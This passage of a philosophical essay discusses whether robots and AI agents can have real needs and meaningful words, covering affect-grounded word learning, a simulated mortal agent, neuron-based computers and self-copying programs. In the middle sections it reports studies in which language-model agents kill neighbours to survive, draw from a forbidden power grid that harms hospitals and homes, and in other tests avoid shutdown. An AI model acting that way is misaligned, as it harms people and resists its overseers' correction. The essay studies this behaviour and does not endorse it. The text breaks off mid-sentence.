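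In such a robot, a word has two separate connections. If somebody shows the robot a charger and says "charger", the robot can connect the word with how the charger looks, much as Harnad proposed, and with the rise in energy from charging. If the robot's battery no longer needed charging, the second connection would become useless, but the robot could still pick out the charger when somebody named it.

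In *The Role of the Caregiver's Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning*, Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero had a simulated humanoid robot, Reachy, learn words by asking for things. The robot had three needs, which they called hunger, thirst and curiosity. A number for each need fell over time, and the right object raised it again. Seeing an object that could satisfy a need also strengthened the robot's motivation to satisfy it, as the sight of a drink can make a person thirstier.

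When one need outweighed the others, the robot produced one of ten two-syllable words, such as "maba" or "wada". At first it chose at random. A caregiver, who did not know which need was active, handed it an object. If the object satisfied the need, the robot raised its antennae and the word received a reward of 1. Otherwise it lowered its antennae and the word received −1, which made the robot less likely to use that word for that need again.

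Lemhaouri and colleagues measured learning by the average reward over the last 50 exchanges, averaged over 100 repetitions. Learning converged after about 75 exchanges. In their example, the robot settled on "maba" for hunger, "waba" for thirst and "babe" for curiosity. They also tested a caregiver who handed over objects at random for a while, and one who used the timing of the robot's needs to make better guesses. They concluded that responsive caregivers can make learning faster and more stable, as research on infants suggests.

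The caregiver also has to learn the robot's words. To make this easier, Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, had the robot show that each need was satisfied with a different movement. It moved its arms happily after a cookie, nodded after a drink and wagged its antennae after a teddy bear. In the control condition, it made the same movements at random. Only six people took part, three in each condition, for about 10 minutes each. The robot's average reward over the last five exchanges was higher when its movements matched its needs, but learning did not fully converge in either condition.

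Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, repeated the test with 28 people and a vocabulary of three words. Each person completed 25 trials in each of four conditions. The robot's movements were either specific to its needs or random, and it either always used the word that had worked best so far or tried a random word a tenth of the time. The table shows the average reward in the last eight trials. A correct object earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the share of correct objects can be calculated from the average reward. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

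| Robot's movements | Robot's choice of words | Average reward | Correct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the need | Always the best so far | 0.47 | 74% |
| Specific to the need | Sometimes random | 0.30 | 65% |
| Random | Always the best so far | 0.17 | 59% |
| Random | Sometimes random | 0.26 | 63% |

Need-specific movements made a statistically significant difference overall. But the measure can't separate the robot's learning from the person's, because a reward requires both a consistent word from the robot and a person who has worked out what the word is for. Some errors had nothing to do with learning, since several people pressed the wrong key by accident or couldn't tell "bada" from "paba".

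These robots learned to use words, but it is hard to say what the words mean. "Maba" could mean "cookie", "I am hungry" or "give me something to eat". All three translations fit everything the robot does, because the cookie is the only thing in the simulation that satisfies hunger. An experimenter could begin to distinguish them by adding a second food, or by checking whether the robot says "maba" when it sees a cookie but isn't hungry. Lemhaouri and colleagues also trained the robot separately to name objects it could see, but that training relied on visual features and would work for objects that satisfied no need.

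There isn't much speaker meaning here either. A robot that says "maba" because saying it has led to cookies before doesn't need any idea of what the caregiver believes. The word works more like a newborn's cry, which brings food even though the baby doesn't intend anyone to recognise an intention.

The learning also probably does not require a need. The learning rule uses a hidden state, a choice of words and a reward when the listener responds correctly. Suppose a program picked one of three colours at random in each round and earned a point if its partner handed over a block of that colour. It could learn three words in the same way, though it would lack the regular rise and fall of needs that helps a caregiver guess what is needed. Chen and Chen also point out that Reachy can continue just as well when its needs go unmet.

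### An agent that can die

Chen and Chen's own experiment, published in August 2026, removes this last limitation, at least in simulation. Their *Embodied Mortal Agent* has a health score that can only fall, and it dies when the score reaches zero. They built it to meet three conditions for using language as an agent, taken from Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann: a body, participation with others, and precariousness.

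The agent begins with a health of 350, and each damaging event reduces it as follows:

$$\text{new health} = h - b\left(2 - \frac{h}{350}\right)(1 + \eta)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's health before the event, $b$ is the basic damage of the event and $\eta$ is a random variation of up to 30% either way. Health can't fall below zero. The fragility factor $2 - h/350$ is 1 at full health and approaches 2 near death, so the same event does more damage to a weaker agent.

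The agent spends its life answering or refusing requests. Each encounter includes four ageing events with a basic damage of 1, so it costs a healthy agent about 4 points. An agent that stayed silent and received no protection would last about 61 encounters. A partner who chooses to protect the agent prevents all the damage from ageing in that encounter. The agent has four possible actions:

| Action | Basic damage from acting | Can it bring protection? |
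|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | 0 | No |
| Refuse, and appeal for protection | 0.25 | Yes |
| Answer, and appeal for protection by expressing vulnerability | 1.75 | Yes |
| Answer, and ask for protection in return | 1.75 | Yes |

A healthy agent loses 1.75 points if it answers and its partner protects it, 5.75 if it answers and its partner doesn't, and 4 if it stays silent. Answering is therefore better than silence if the chance of protection is above about 44%. The agent has to learn from experience how likely protection is.

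Requests come in two styles, polite and transactional. A language encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, represents the style of each request. The agent then estimates how likely each of the three speaking actions is to bring protection, based on its experience with the present partner and with others, and gives more weight to past requests with a similar style. It draws a plausible value from each estimate and uses it to calculate how long it can expect to live after each action. Drawing values this way leads the agent to try uncertain actions more often. It picks the action with the longest expected life, and a separate component produces a fixed text for that action.

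#### Opposite histories

To test whether the agent's responses came from experience, Chen and Chen raised agents among two kinds of partner. "Aligned" partners tended to protect an agent that answered a polite request with an appeal, or a transactional request with a proposed exchange. "Mirrored" partners tended to protect an agent that did the reverse. After up to 60 encounters, they tested the agents on new questions from unfamiliar partners and scored how closely each agent's choices between appeals and exchanges followed the pattern its own partners had rewarded, with 0 meaning no tendency.

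The score started at 0. By the end of training, the two groups had learned opposite responses to the same requests, with average scores between 0.195 and 0.222. Agents whose partners had no consistent preference scored −0.016, which is not distinguishable from 0. Chen and Chen also shuffled the request styles in the agents' records but left the actions and outcomes unchanged. Agents with intact records scored 0.229 higher than agents with shuffled records, and 0.236 higher in a second run with new agents. Each run used 200 trained agents, half aligned and half mirrored.

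These results show that the agents learned from their partners which response to give to each style. This learning was useful, because when the researchers forced agents to give the response their partners preferred instead of the other kind, the chance of protection rose by 0.34 in the main run and 0.33 in the second. Agents could also learn about a partner who broke the usual pattern. Over 20 encounters with such a partner, personal experience raised the chance of choosing the right action by about 0.36 to 0.38, and the agents lived a little over three rounds longer.

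The agent's health affected its choices much less. The researchers changed the health of trained agents and measured how far the probabilities of the four actions shifted. They then repeated the test with agents that ignored their health when deciding. Taking health into account increased the shift by only about 0.05, or five percentage points of probability moved from some actions to others. One likely reason is that fragility multiplies the damage from speaking and from ageing alike, so the balance between them stays much the same until the agent is close to death.

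#### Removing mortality

Chen and Chen then made three versions of each trained agent. In the mortal version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the reset version, the agent lost health during an encounter but regained it before the next one. In the non-mortal version, health never changed. All three kept their memories and continued to learn about their partners. The table gives results for the main run first, then the second run.

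| | Mortal | Reset | Non-mortal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned link between style and response | Yes, 0.195 to 0.222 across the groups after training | Yes, 0.216 and 0.203 | Yes |
| Increase in chance of protection from giving the preferred answer | 0.297 and 0.305 | 0.297 and 0.305 | 0.297 and 0.305 |
| Effect of the preferred answer on the body in the same encounter | Yes | Yes, 0.297 and 0.305 rounds of expected life | None |
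| Effect on the body at the start of the next encounter | Yes | 0 | None |
| Extra turns alive, out of 40, from using style and partner to decide | 1.29 and 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

The learned link between wording and response remained when the researchers removed mortality. In the reset version, the link was about as strong as it had been after training, and the preferred answer worked equally well with partners in all three versions. Only the mortal version carried the bodily effects of a good or bad answer into the next encounter.

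Chen and Chen conclude that mortality makes its own contribution, because it connects what the agent says with the future of its body. This is true, but the experiment's design guarantees much of it. If the program restores an agent's health after every encounter, no answer can affect its health at the start of the next one. The finding that the use of language did not deteriorate is more informative.

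The reset and non-mortal agents still had a goal. They earned 4 points for protection and lost points equal to the basic damage of each action, so protection was worth as much relative to the damage from speaking as it is for a healthy mortal agent. In the main run, reset agents that used style and partner to decide scored about 5.8 points more than agents that ignored both. The agents therefore continued to use what they had learned when an ordinary scoring goal replaced the goal of staying alive. This fits the weakest claim about meaning, that it requires a goal, and is evidence against the idea that only agents that can die can use language in this way.

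The agents probably didn't need to be mortal to learn the link, although all of them were mortal when they learned it and the experiment doesn't test this directly. Their learning rule counts how often each action brought protection after requests of a similar style, and health doesn't affect the count. An agent that had never been mortal could collect the same evidence, as long as it had some reason to try the different actions.

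#### What the agent's words mean

The encoder represents the style of a request rather than its subject, so the agent learns nothing about semantic content. The same answer benefits the agent whether a polite partner asks about train times or tulips. The agent also didn't have to discover how polite English differs from transactional English, because its encoder was already trained, and what such encoders capture about English comes ultimately from human writers. The agent added only an expectation about how partners would react.

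The agent comes closer than Reachy to speaker meaning, because it predicts how a partner will respond and chooses its words accordingly. But such prediction isn't enough for speaker meaning. A person can learn that a vending machine responds better to a firm push than to a gentle one without meaning anything to the machine by pushing it. The partners in the experiment were scripts that protected the agent with fixed probabilities. They had no beliefs for the agent to influence and couldn't recognise its intentions. The agent also couldn't rephrase an appeal, make a promise or explain itself, because it had only four actions, each with a fixed text.

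Chen and Chen count their agent as a linguistic agent under their own definition, but they interpret language broadly. They say a news service that learns from readers' clicks participates in language, though it has no body and nothing to lose. They also count six earlier systems as full linguistic agents, including one by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man in which agents share food. They acknowledge that their agent doesn't produce itself as a living thing does, and that they tested only one configuration of body, partners and learning rule.

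The experiment bears most directly on significance. A polite request has a different practical value for an agent raised among aligned partners than for one raised among mirrored partners, and in the mortal version a bad answer shortens the agent's life. If a falling health score can be bad for a program at all, then words have come to matter to this program.

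## When survival behaviour counts as a real need

Whether a falling health score can be bad for Chen and Chen's mortal agent depends on what it takes to have a need, a condition whose failure is bad for the agent itself. There are at least five candidate tests:

1. *Behaviour*: the agent acts in ways that help it survive.
2. *Lasting loss*: what the agent loses stays lost and limits what it can do later.
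3. *Physical risk*: the physical system that does the agent's processing is itself in danger.
4. *Self-production*: the system makes its own parts.
5. *Feeling*: the agent feels the need, as a person feels hunger.

The table applies these tests to a bacterium, a robot that recharges its own battery, a simulated creature that dies when its energy score reaches zero, and a language model agent whose designers have told it that it may run out of energy.

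| Test | Bacterium | Robot with a battery | Simulated creature | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Lasting loss | Yes | Partly | Yes, unless someone restores a saved copy | Only within one run |
| Physical risk | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Self-production | Yes | No | At most in simulation | No |
| Feeling | Unknown | No good evidence | Disputed | No good evidence |

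A battery-powered robot is hard to classify. When its battery goes flat, its processor stops but is undamaged, and anyone can restart it by plugging it in, so running out of charge is more like fainting than starving. But the robot can also be permanently damaged, since its battery loses capacity with use and a fall down the stairs can smash its computer.

For the language model agent, "energy" is a number in the text that the software sends to the model. The servers use about the same electricity whether that number is 343 or 3. When the number reaches zero, the software stops requesting this agent's next action from the model. The model doesn't change, and it still processes other people's requests.

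Behaviour alone is a poor test, because a patient in a coma needs oxygen but does nothing to get it. Feeling seems to be enough for a real need, since a low battery that made a robot suffer would be bad for the robot even if it could never die. But feeling may not be necessary, because a drought seems bad for an oak that feels nothing. Most of the dispute about machines therefore concerns lasting loss, physical risk and self-production.

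### Language models in survival worlds

Language model agents can pass the behaviour test in simulations. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by stepping on an energy source. At each step, the software described the agent's surroundings and condition in text, and the model generated its reasoning, an action and a note to remember. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers told the agents that they would die if they ran out of energy, but never asked them to survive.

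In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. The researchers ran it with their usual prompt and again with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a patch of poison, and they warned the agent in the prompt that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

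| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Did the task, safe route | Did the task, poison route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
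| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The figures are consistent with six trials per condition, so 83% probably means five trials out of six. With so few trials, only the largest differences are worth interpreting. These models are also no longer the most capable.

Some agents explained their attacks in terms of survival, and one apologised to its victim first. But five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials with the usual prompt, although its own energy was running out too.

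In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) made the choice a moral one. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt included a warning that using the grid was forbidden and would harm people. Even when power was scarce, all four could survive by sharing the battery equally. In the two easier conditions, they started with enough power to last all 13 turns.

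Across 570 runs with 11 models, the agents almost never transferred power. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the forbidden grid, even when power was scarce. The four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 31.3 times per run under scarcity and 19.7 times when power was most plentiful. In the plentiful condition they took nearly 200 units from the grid, even though they already had enough power and four agents use only 52 units in 13 turns. Scarcity made a significant difference to five of the 11 models, so need did affect some agents' behaviour, but it can't explain most of what Qwen took.

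Mohammadi and Yavari also gave agents artificial guilt. Using the forbidden grid raised a number called "cortisol". When that number passed a threshold, the software added a first-person sentence to the agent's input, saying it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. A second number, "endorphin", rewarded cooperation in the same way. Under scarcity, the two together cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 69% of its turns to 15%. Some agents apologised or gave power away. The agents had read that they felt guilty and acted accordingly, which is a good reason not to treat such behaviour as evidence of feeling.

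### Imitation, a means to an end, or a drive

Survival behaviour in a language model has at least three possible explanations. The model may be imitating how people write about danger. It may be protecting itself as a means to some other goal. Or it may have a drive to survive that doesn't depend on any other goal.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival habits from human text, which is full of them. Their prompts referred to dying and killing and listed each agent's age as "steps survived", which gave the models plenty to imitate. Imitation would explain why GPT-4o attacked so much less when told it was in a game. Creatures in stories about limited energy usually have offspring, so imitation would also explain why agents reproduced unprompted, even though doing so used up three energy sources each time and brought them no benefit.

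Masumori and Ikegami interpret the game prompt differently. They think GPT-4o's change of behaviour may show that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct and not from playing a game. A person would also behave differently on learning that a threat was only part of a game, so sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out a drive. But the person would be right to relax because the danger had turned out to be unreal, whereas the sentence added to GPT-4o's prompt didn't change what would happen when the energy ran out.

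A goal's origin matters less than whether the tendency persists when the wording and the situation change, because the origin doesn't settle whether the goal is the agent's own.

The idea that survival is a means to other goals goes back to Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 argument that Masumori and Ikegami cite, he claimed that a capable system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it usually can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. A chess program that could plan beyond the board would have a reason to avoid being switched off during a game, even if it had no goal of surviving for its own sake. This behaviour would require only a goal, so it would support only the weakest claim about meaning.

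This could explain why some agents avoided the poison, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. A better experiment would put the poison just beyond the treasure and ask the agent to step onto it after finishing the task. An agent that protected itself only for the sake of the treasure would have no reason to refuse. Omohundro's argument applies less easily to the two starving agents, because nobody had given them a task that surviving would help them complete. The goal of Mohammadi and Yavari's agents was survival itself, so their efforts to survive could simply be obedience.

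A model's own survival drive should appear across different situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a possible candidate because it attacked in half the trials whether or not the prompt mentioned a game. But in every trial of the poison experiment, it followed instructions and took the route that it had read would kill it. GPT-4o both attacked and avoided the poison, but one sentence stopped most of its attacks. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models in other tests have acted to avoid being shut down, behaviour that could also fit any of the three explanations.

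It is also unclear what a survival drive in these simulations would protect. Mohammadi and Yavari's four agents were copies of one model, and the model would be unaffected whichever of them survived. A drive to preserve the model would give the agents no reason to compete with one another. If anything in these simulations has an interest in surviving, it is the individual character, which consists of a name, a few numbers and a short memory.

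Chen and Chen accept such characters as precarious. Their definition requires that an agent's ability to continue can fail, that the agent's actions affect whether it fails, and that this influences what the agent does later. Characters in both survival worlds meet these conditions, because a character that runs out of energy never acts again. The definition in effect combines the tests of behaviour and lasting loss, but leaves out physical risk, the test that poses a problem for simulated agents.

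### Whether a simulated need is a need

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. One of his arguments is that simulating a process usually doesn't produce it: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A simulation produces the real process only if that process is itself a kind of computation, as playing chess is but digestion isn't.

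Some people reply that a simulated storm might feel wet to a simulated person inside it. Seth answers that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute.

A simulated need could be a real need, just as a simulated game of chess is a real game, or it could only represent one, as simulated rain represents rain. It seems more like simulated rain if needing energy means that a physical process will stop without it. When a bacterium runs out of energy, the molecular pumps in its membrane stop working. When a simulated creature's energy reaches zero, it dies only because a programmer wrote a rule that deletes it, and the programmer could remove the rule without supplying any energy.

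A real need can depend on a rule that somebody made up. If captors will kill a hostage unless they receive a ransom, he really needs the ransom, even though the captors chose to make his survival depend on it. But unlike a simulated creature, the hostage already has a life to lose. Deleting the creature ends something, but that alone doesn't make deletion bad for the creature, just as wiping the board ends a chess game without harming the game.

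Seth also argues that what a living thing does is hard to separate from what it is made of. For example, some of the electrical spikes neurons use to signal may also protect the cells from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Even a bacterium's swimming towards food may be inseparable from its metabolism. Like Jaeger, he contrasts this with ordinary software, which can run on any suitable machine. He discusses *mortal computation*, Geoffrey Hinton's idea of programs so closely tied to their hardware that they can't outlast it.

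Depending on its hardware isn't enough to give an agent a need, though. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process like natural selection to configure chips, and some of the configurations depended on the temperature of the room. A chip that works only in a warm room does nothing to stay warm, and it seems no worse off if the room cools and it fails.

A backup makes a simulated creature's death less serious, but it doesn't remove every need. Software isn't unusual in surviving a pause, since laboratories freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. But a saved file can also restore a simulated creature exactly after it dies, which nobody can do for a bacterium from a record of its state. Even if someone could one day restore people from records, hunger would still be bad for them while it lasted.

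Seth concedes that a physical robot could need energy and need to keep its structure intact, which would give it a real, though non-biological, form of homeostasis, but he says it would still lack autopoiesis. He also allows that life might not have to be based on carbon. So he rules out today's software much more firmly than he rules out every possible machine.

The philosopher Margaret Boden had already drawn similar lines between machines. Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, accepts that life requires metabolism but distinguishes three senses of the word:

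| Sense of metabolism | Can virtual creatures be alive? | Can non-biochemical robots be alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest, which physical existence in a computer's electronics can satisfy | Yes | Not excluded |
| Intermediate, which virtual creatures fail because they have no bodies | No | Some of them |
| Strictest, which requires a body that produces itself and balances complex exchanges of energy | No | No |

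In an earlier version, Boden (1998) describes many artificial-life programs as crude simulations of metabolism. Even these are not alive in the strictest sense.

The intermediate sense of "alive" roughly matches the test of physical risk, and the strictest sense includes self-production. A robot that depends on its battery could therefore be alive in one reasonable sense and not in another, even if everyone agrees on how it works. It remains an open question which sense matters for having a need. A robot that had to keep repairing itself could have a lot at stake even if a factory made its spare parts.

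### An agent with three competing needs

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, think a simulation can have real stakes. They are developing an agent that has to meet three needs in a virtual world. It has no direct access to its simulated body or surroundings, only limited signals about them. It infers which need is most pressing and chooses the actions it expects will help it survive.

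Solms and colleagues argue that an organism can't treat its needs as a single total. Suppose an animal in a burning building scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it only had to reduce the total of 16, it could move away from the flames, ignore the lack of oxygen, and suffocate. The animal has to track each need separately and decide which comes first. Solms and colleagues think this is what feelings are for. On their account, a feeling is a state that is good or bad for the organism, differs in kind from its other needs, and takes priority at that moment.

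Solms and colleagues say that a language model's false answer has no consequences for its survival, whereas their agent moves towards its own "oblivion" if it misjudges its needs. This is true of an ordinary chatbot, but a language model agent in Masumori and Ikegami's world also dies if it makes bad enough choices. The clearer difference is that Solms and colleagues' agent was built around its needs, while the language model is only given a description of its needs. This makes their agent's survival behaviour less likely to be imitation, but it doesn't put the computer running the agent at risk.

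Solms and colleagues propose testing their agent for feeling with a method from animal research. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which have no nutritional value, and many scientists take this as evidence that the fish enjoy them. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to a place whose signals used to mean that a need would be met, even after those signals had become misleading. They concede that this wouldn't prove the agent has feelings, since an agent with a faulty sensor and no feelings could do the same. They therefore base their case on how the agent works, especially its uncertainty about its own condition.

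But a system can be uncertain about its condition without feeling anything. A phone estimates its remaining battery life from imperfect measurements, and nobody concludes that it feels worried. Solms and colleagues could reply that a phone has only one such need and doesn't organise its behaviour around it. Even so, their account assumes that the right organisation is enough for feeling, which Seth denies.

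They also claim more support from Seth than his article gives. They take his remark about robots with real homeostasis to mean that such robots would be artificially alive and conscious. Seth says a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, but he doesn't say that homeostasis would be enough to make it so. His remark was also about physical robots, whereas their agent is a simulation. They cite work by Karl Friston as proof that engineers can create autopoiesis artificially, but that work was a simulation too.

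### Whether life is the right dividing line

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts much of Seth's biology and welcomes his focus on living things, but objects to explaining their behaviour as an effort to reduce surprise. A male funnel-web spider can live for decades in his den, ambushing whatever passes. His life there is safe and predictable, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out and take risks to mate.

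In reply to similar objections, Seth has said that an organism must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction isn't a way of keeping things the same. A male spider that stays in his den maintains homeostasis, but he fails in evolutionary terms because he doesn't reproduce.

This is also a problem for the five tests, because most of them treat survival as the basic need. Evolution has given the spider a tendency to risk his life to mate. The biology doesn't settle whether mating is good for the spider himself. But if engineers gave a robot only a drive to stay alive, they would be copying only part of what motivates even a spider.

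In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner suspects that most of the features Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already build robots, which have bodies, and chips whose timing resembles that of neurons. If such features are enough for consciousness, machines may soon be conscious. If defenders of biological naturalism respond by choosing whatever feature machines still lack, they will keep changing their theory to fit the conclusion that machines aren't conscious.

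The same could happen with needs. A critic might ask for physical risk until robots have it, then for self-repair, and then for self-production. Self-production began as an account of cells, so it wasn't invented to exclude recent machines. But its defenders still need to explain why a system without it can have nothing at stake.

Kleiner suggests avoiding this problem by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. Engineers then couldn't build a conscious machine if they needed such a description to do it. Like Menant's principle about transfer, this definition doesn't rule out a conscious machine that came about without anyone having the description.

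In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two claims that biological naturalists might make. The first is that computers can't do something that consciousness requires. Its defenders must identify the ability and show that computers can't have it, and Schwitzgebel points out that most leading candidates, such as monitoring one's own states, look achievable. The second is that a computer could match a conscious animal in behaviour and general mental organisation and still lack consciousness because of what it is made of. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks that it separates consciousness from the rest of psychology and that its defenders bear the burden of proof. He adds that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many materials, and that it would be strange if only those like us were conscious.

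Systems that behave identically can still have different needs. Two robots could run the same program and behave identically for an hour, even though one was on mains power and the other on a battery that was about to run out. It makes sense that this hidden physical difference would affect what each robot needs. It would be much stranger if unplugging the mains-powered robot changed what its word "acid" referred to.

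### From consciousness to meaning

All these arguments about life are mainly about consciousness, so they need another premise to support a conclusion about meaning. To apply to significance, they would need the premise that nothing can matter to an agent that can't feel. This is plausible if "matter" means that the agent cares, but less plausible if it means only that something is bad for the agent, as a drought is for an oak.

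For semantic content, the premise would be that only a conscious being can have thoughts or words that are about anything. Taken literally, this is too strong, because someone in dreamless sleep still believes that acid burns, and that belief is about acid. Searle later argued that unconscious states have content only because they could become conscious, which would weaken the premise to a claim about beings capable of consciousness. Seth doesn't argue for either version. In a footnote, he says that language models might need a body for genuine understanding, but he treats this as independent of consciousness.

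Even the weaker premise would not by itself make a drive to survive necessary, because a being that was conscious but indifferent to its own survival would satisfy it. The drive would be necessary only if consciousness itself depended on a living body's efforts to stay alive. Seth suspects that it does, but says he may be wrong.

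## Evolutionary routes to a stay-alive constraint and to human ones

If Seth is right that consciousness depends on a living body's efforts to stay alive, engineers might do best to start with something already alive. Menant, whose concern was meaning, also started from life. He suggested extending it into an artefact so that the stay-alive constraint came with it. In a second stage, researchers would look for a way to get from that constraint to human ones such as "limit anxiety", roughly as evolution did. The two stages face different problems, and success at the first would not guarantee success at the second.

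### Machines with living neurons

The agent Menant had in mind would be alive, and artificial in the sense that people kept some control over it. He considered two kinds of research promising. Kevin Warwick and colleagues had grown rat neurons on an array of electrodes and used their activity to steer a small wheeled robot. Other engineers had fitted live insects with electronics that controlled their movements. Menant left open whether either method could extend a stay-alive constraint to the machine.

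The best-known later system is DishBrain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), by Brett Kagan and colleagues, describes growing human or rodent neurons on an electrode array and connecting them to a simulation of the video game Pong. Signals from the game stimulated one area of the culture, and activity in another area moved the paddle. As *Playing Brains* explains, the system then gave or withheld stimulation depending on the paddle's performance. The cultures appeared to learn within five minutes, while those in control conditions did not. The learning depended on structured feedback about the results of the cultures' activity.

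Cortical Labs, a company that Kagan co-founded, now sells a computer called the CL1 that contains living human neurons. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, 200,000 neurons on a chip controlled a character in the shooting game Doom, though clumsily, and the character often died. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a rack of twenty CL1s in Singapore with about 16 million neurons in total, for which nobody has published benchmarks. In November 2026, CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* reported that the company had used neurons to steer a robot dog to a target on a simple map.

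These neurons are alive and will die without oxygen and nutrients, so part of each machine has needs. But the machine might only be using cells that have needs, without having any itself. The neurons lose nothing when the Doom character dies. In *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, Jacobs describes the CL1's life-support system, which regulates gases and temperature and filters out waste. It keeps the cells alive for up to six months, after which the owner has to replace them. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that a culture lives longer if it plays better. The robot dog also doesn't look for nutrients when its neurons run short.

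Some uses of the CL1 don't require its cells to pursue anything. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak!* reports that researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln use it for reservoir computing. The neurons turn incoming signals into complicated patterns of activity, and only an outer layer learns to interpret them. Training the system to play Mario Kart this way took minutes instead of days. Other researchers have used ripples in a bucket of water as the reservoir, so the method evidently doesn't depend on the cells' needs.

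Engineers could link the two more closely. If the robot dog had to fetch the culture's nutrients, and a shortage changed how the neurons fired, the dog's mistakes would starve the cells and the shortage would help guide the dog. This would pass the test of physical risk. But neurons are an odd choice for this, because in an animal the gut, lungs and heart keep them supplied, and a neuron can't search for food by itself. Most of the dog's ability to search would have to come from training or from its designers.

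An insect steered by electronics already has hunger and ways of finding food, but the electronics override these in favour of the operator's goal. This doesn't make the electronics hungry. If the engineers left the insect in charge, it would essentially still be an insect, just as a person with a pacemaker is still a person. So the first stage can produce an agent with a real stay-alive constraint, but the clearest cases are organisms with some machinery attached.

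*Diverse Intelligence*, a reply to Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Hybrids make it harder to say where an organism stops and a machine begins. But they all contain living parts, so they aren't evidence that a machine without living parts could have needs.

### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

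Extending life would preserve an existing stay-alive constraint, but evolution might produce a new one, as it once did in lifeless matter. Experiments in digital evolution test a small part of this idea, although many skip the question of how self-copying began. Tierra and Avida, for example, each started with a self-copying program written by a person, then let its copies mutate and compete. In Tierra, "parasites" evolved that exploited other self-copying programs.

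Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random bytes. Their main experiment works as follows:

1. The software creates a pool of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions.
2. It picks two programs at random, joins them end to end and runs them as one. Some instructions copy bytes from one place to another, so the programs can rewrite themselves and each other.
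3. It cuts the result in half, puts both halves back in the pool and repeats the process with other pairs.

The software doesn't reward programs for anything. Yet in 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the pool within 16,000 rounds. A typical one is a short loop that copies a byte, moves on to the next and repeats until it has overwritten its neighbour. Once such a program exists, it spreads because each copy can overwrite another program, and programs that don't copy themselves disappear.

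Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, corrected Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' view that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Their team, which includes some of the same Google researchers, had originally noticed a self-copying program only after it took over the pool. By 2026 they could test each program directly, and they compared interaction with generating programs at random.

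| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copying program |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the pool | 5 million |
| Random, with all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with bytes in the proportions that interaction produces | 1.7 million |
| Random, with about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful extra byte among the instructions | 94,000 |

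With a favourable mix of bytes, self-copying programs arise faster by chance than through interaction, but they still need interaction to spread. Whether they arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none arose from random bytes, but self-copying programs took over when the researchers wrote one by hand and added it to the pool.

Self-perpetuating patterns appeared in these pools of programs without anyone needing to understand life, as they did when life began. However, a self-copying program does nothing to protect itself when another program is about to overwrite it. Menant says that the basic constraint is to stay alive "for individuals and for species", and these programs have something like the constraint for species but not the one for individuals.

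Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave such programs a task and made slow work costly. Each 32-byte program had to calculate the value of a polynomial, such as a quadratic. A program that failed had a 0.3 chance of being allowed to interact. For a program that succeeded, the chance was

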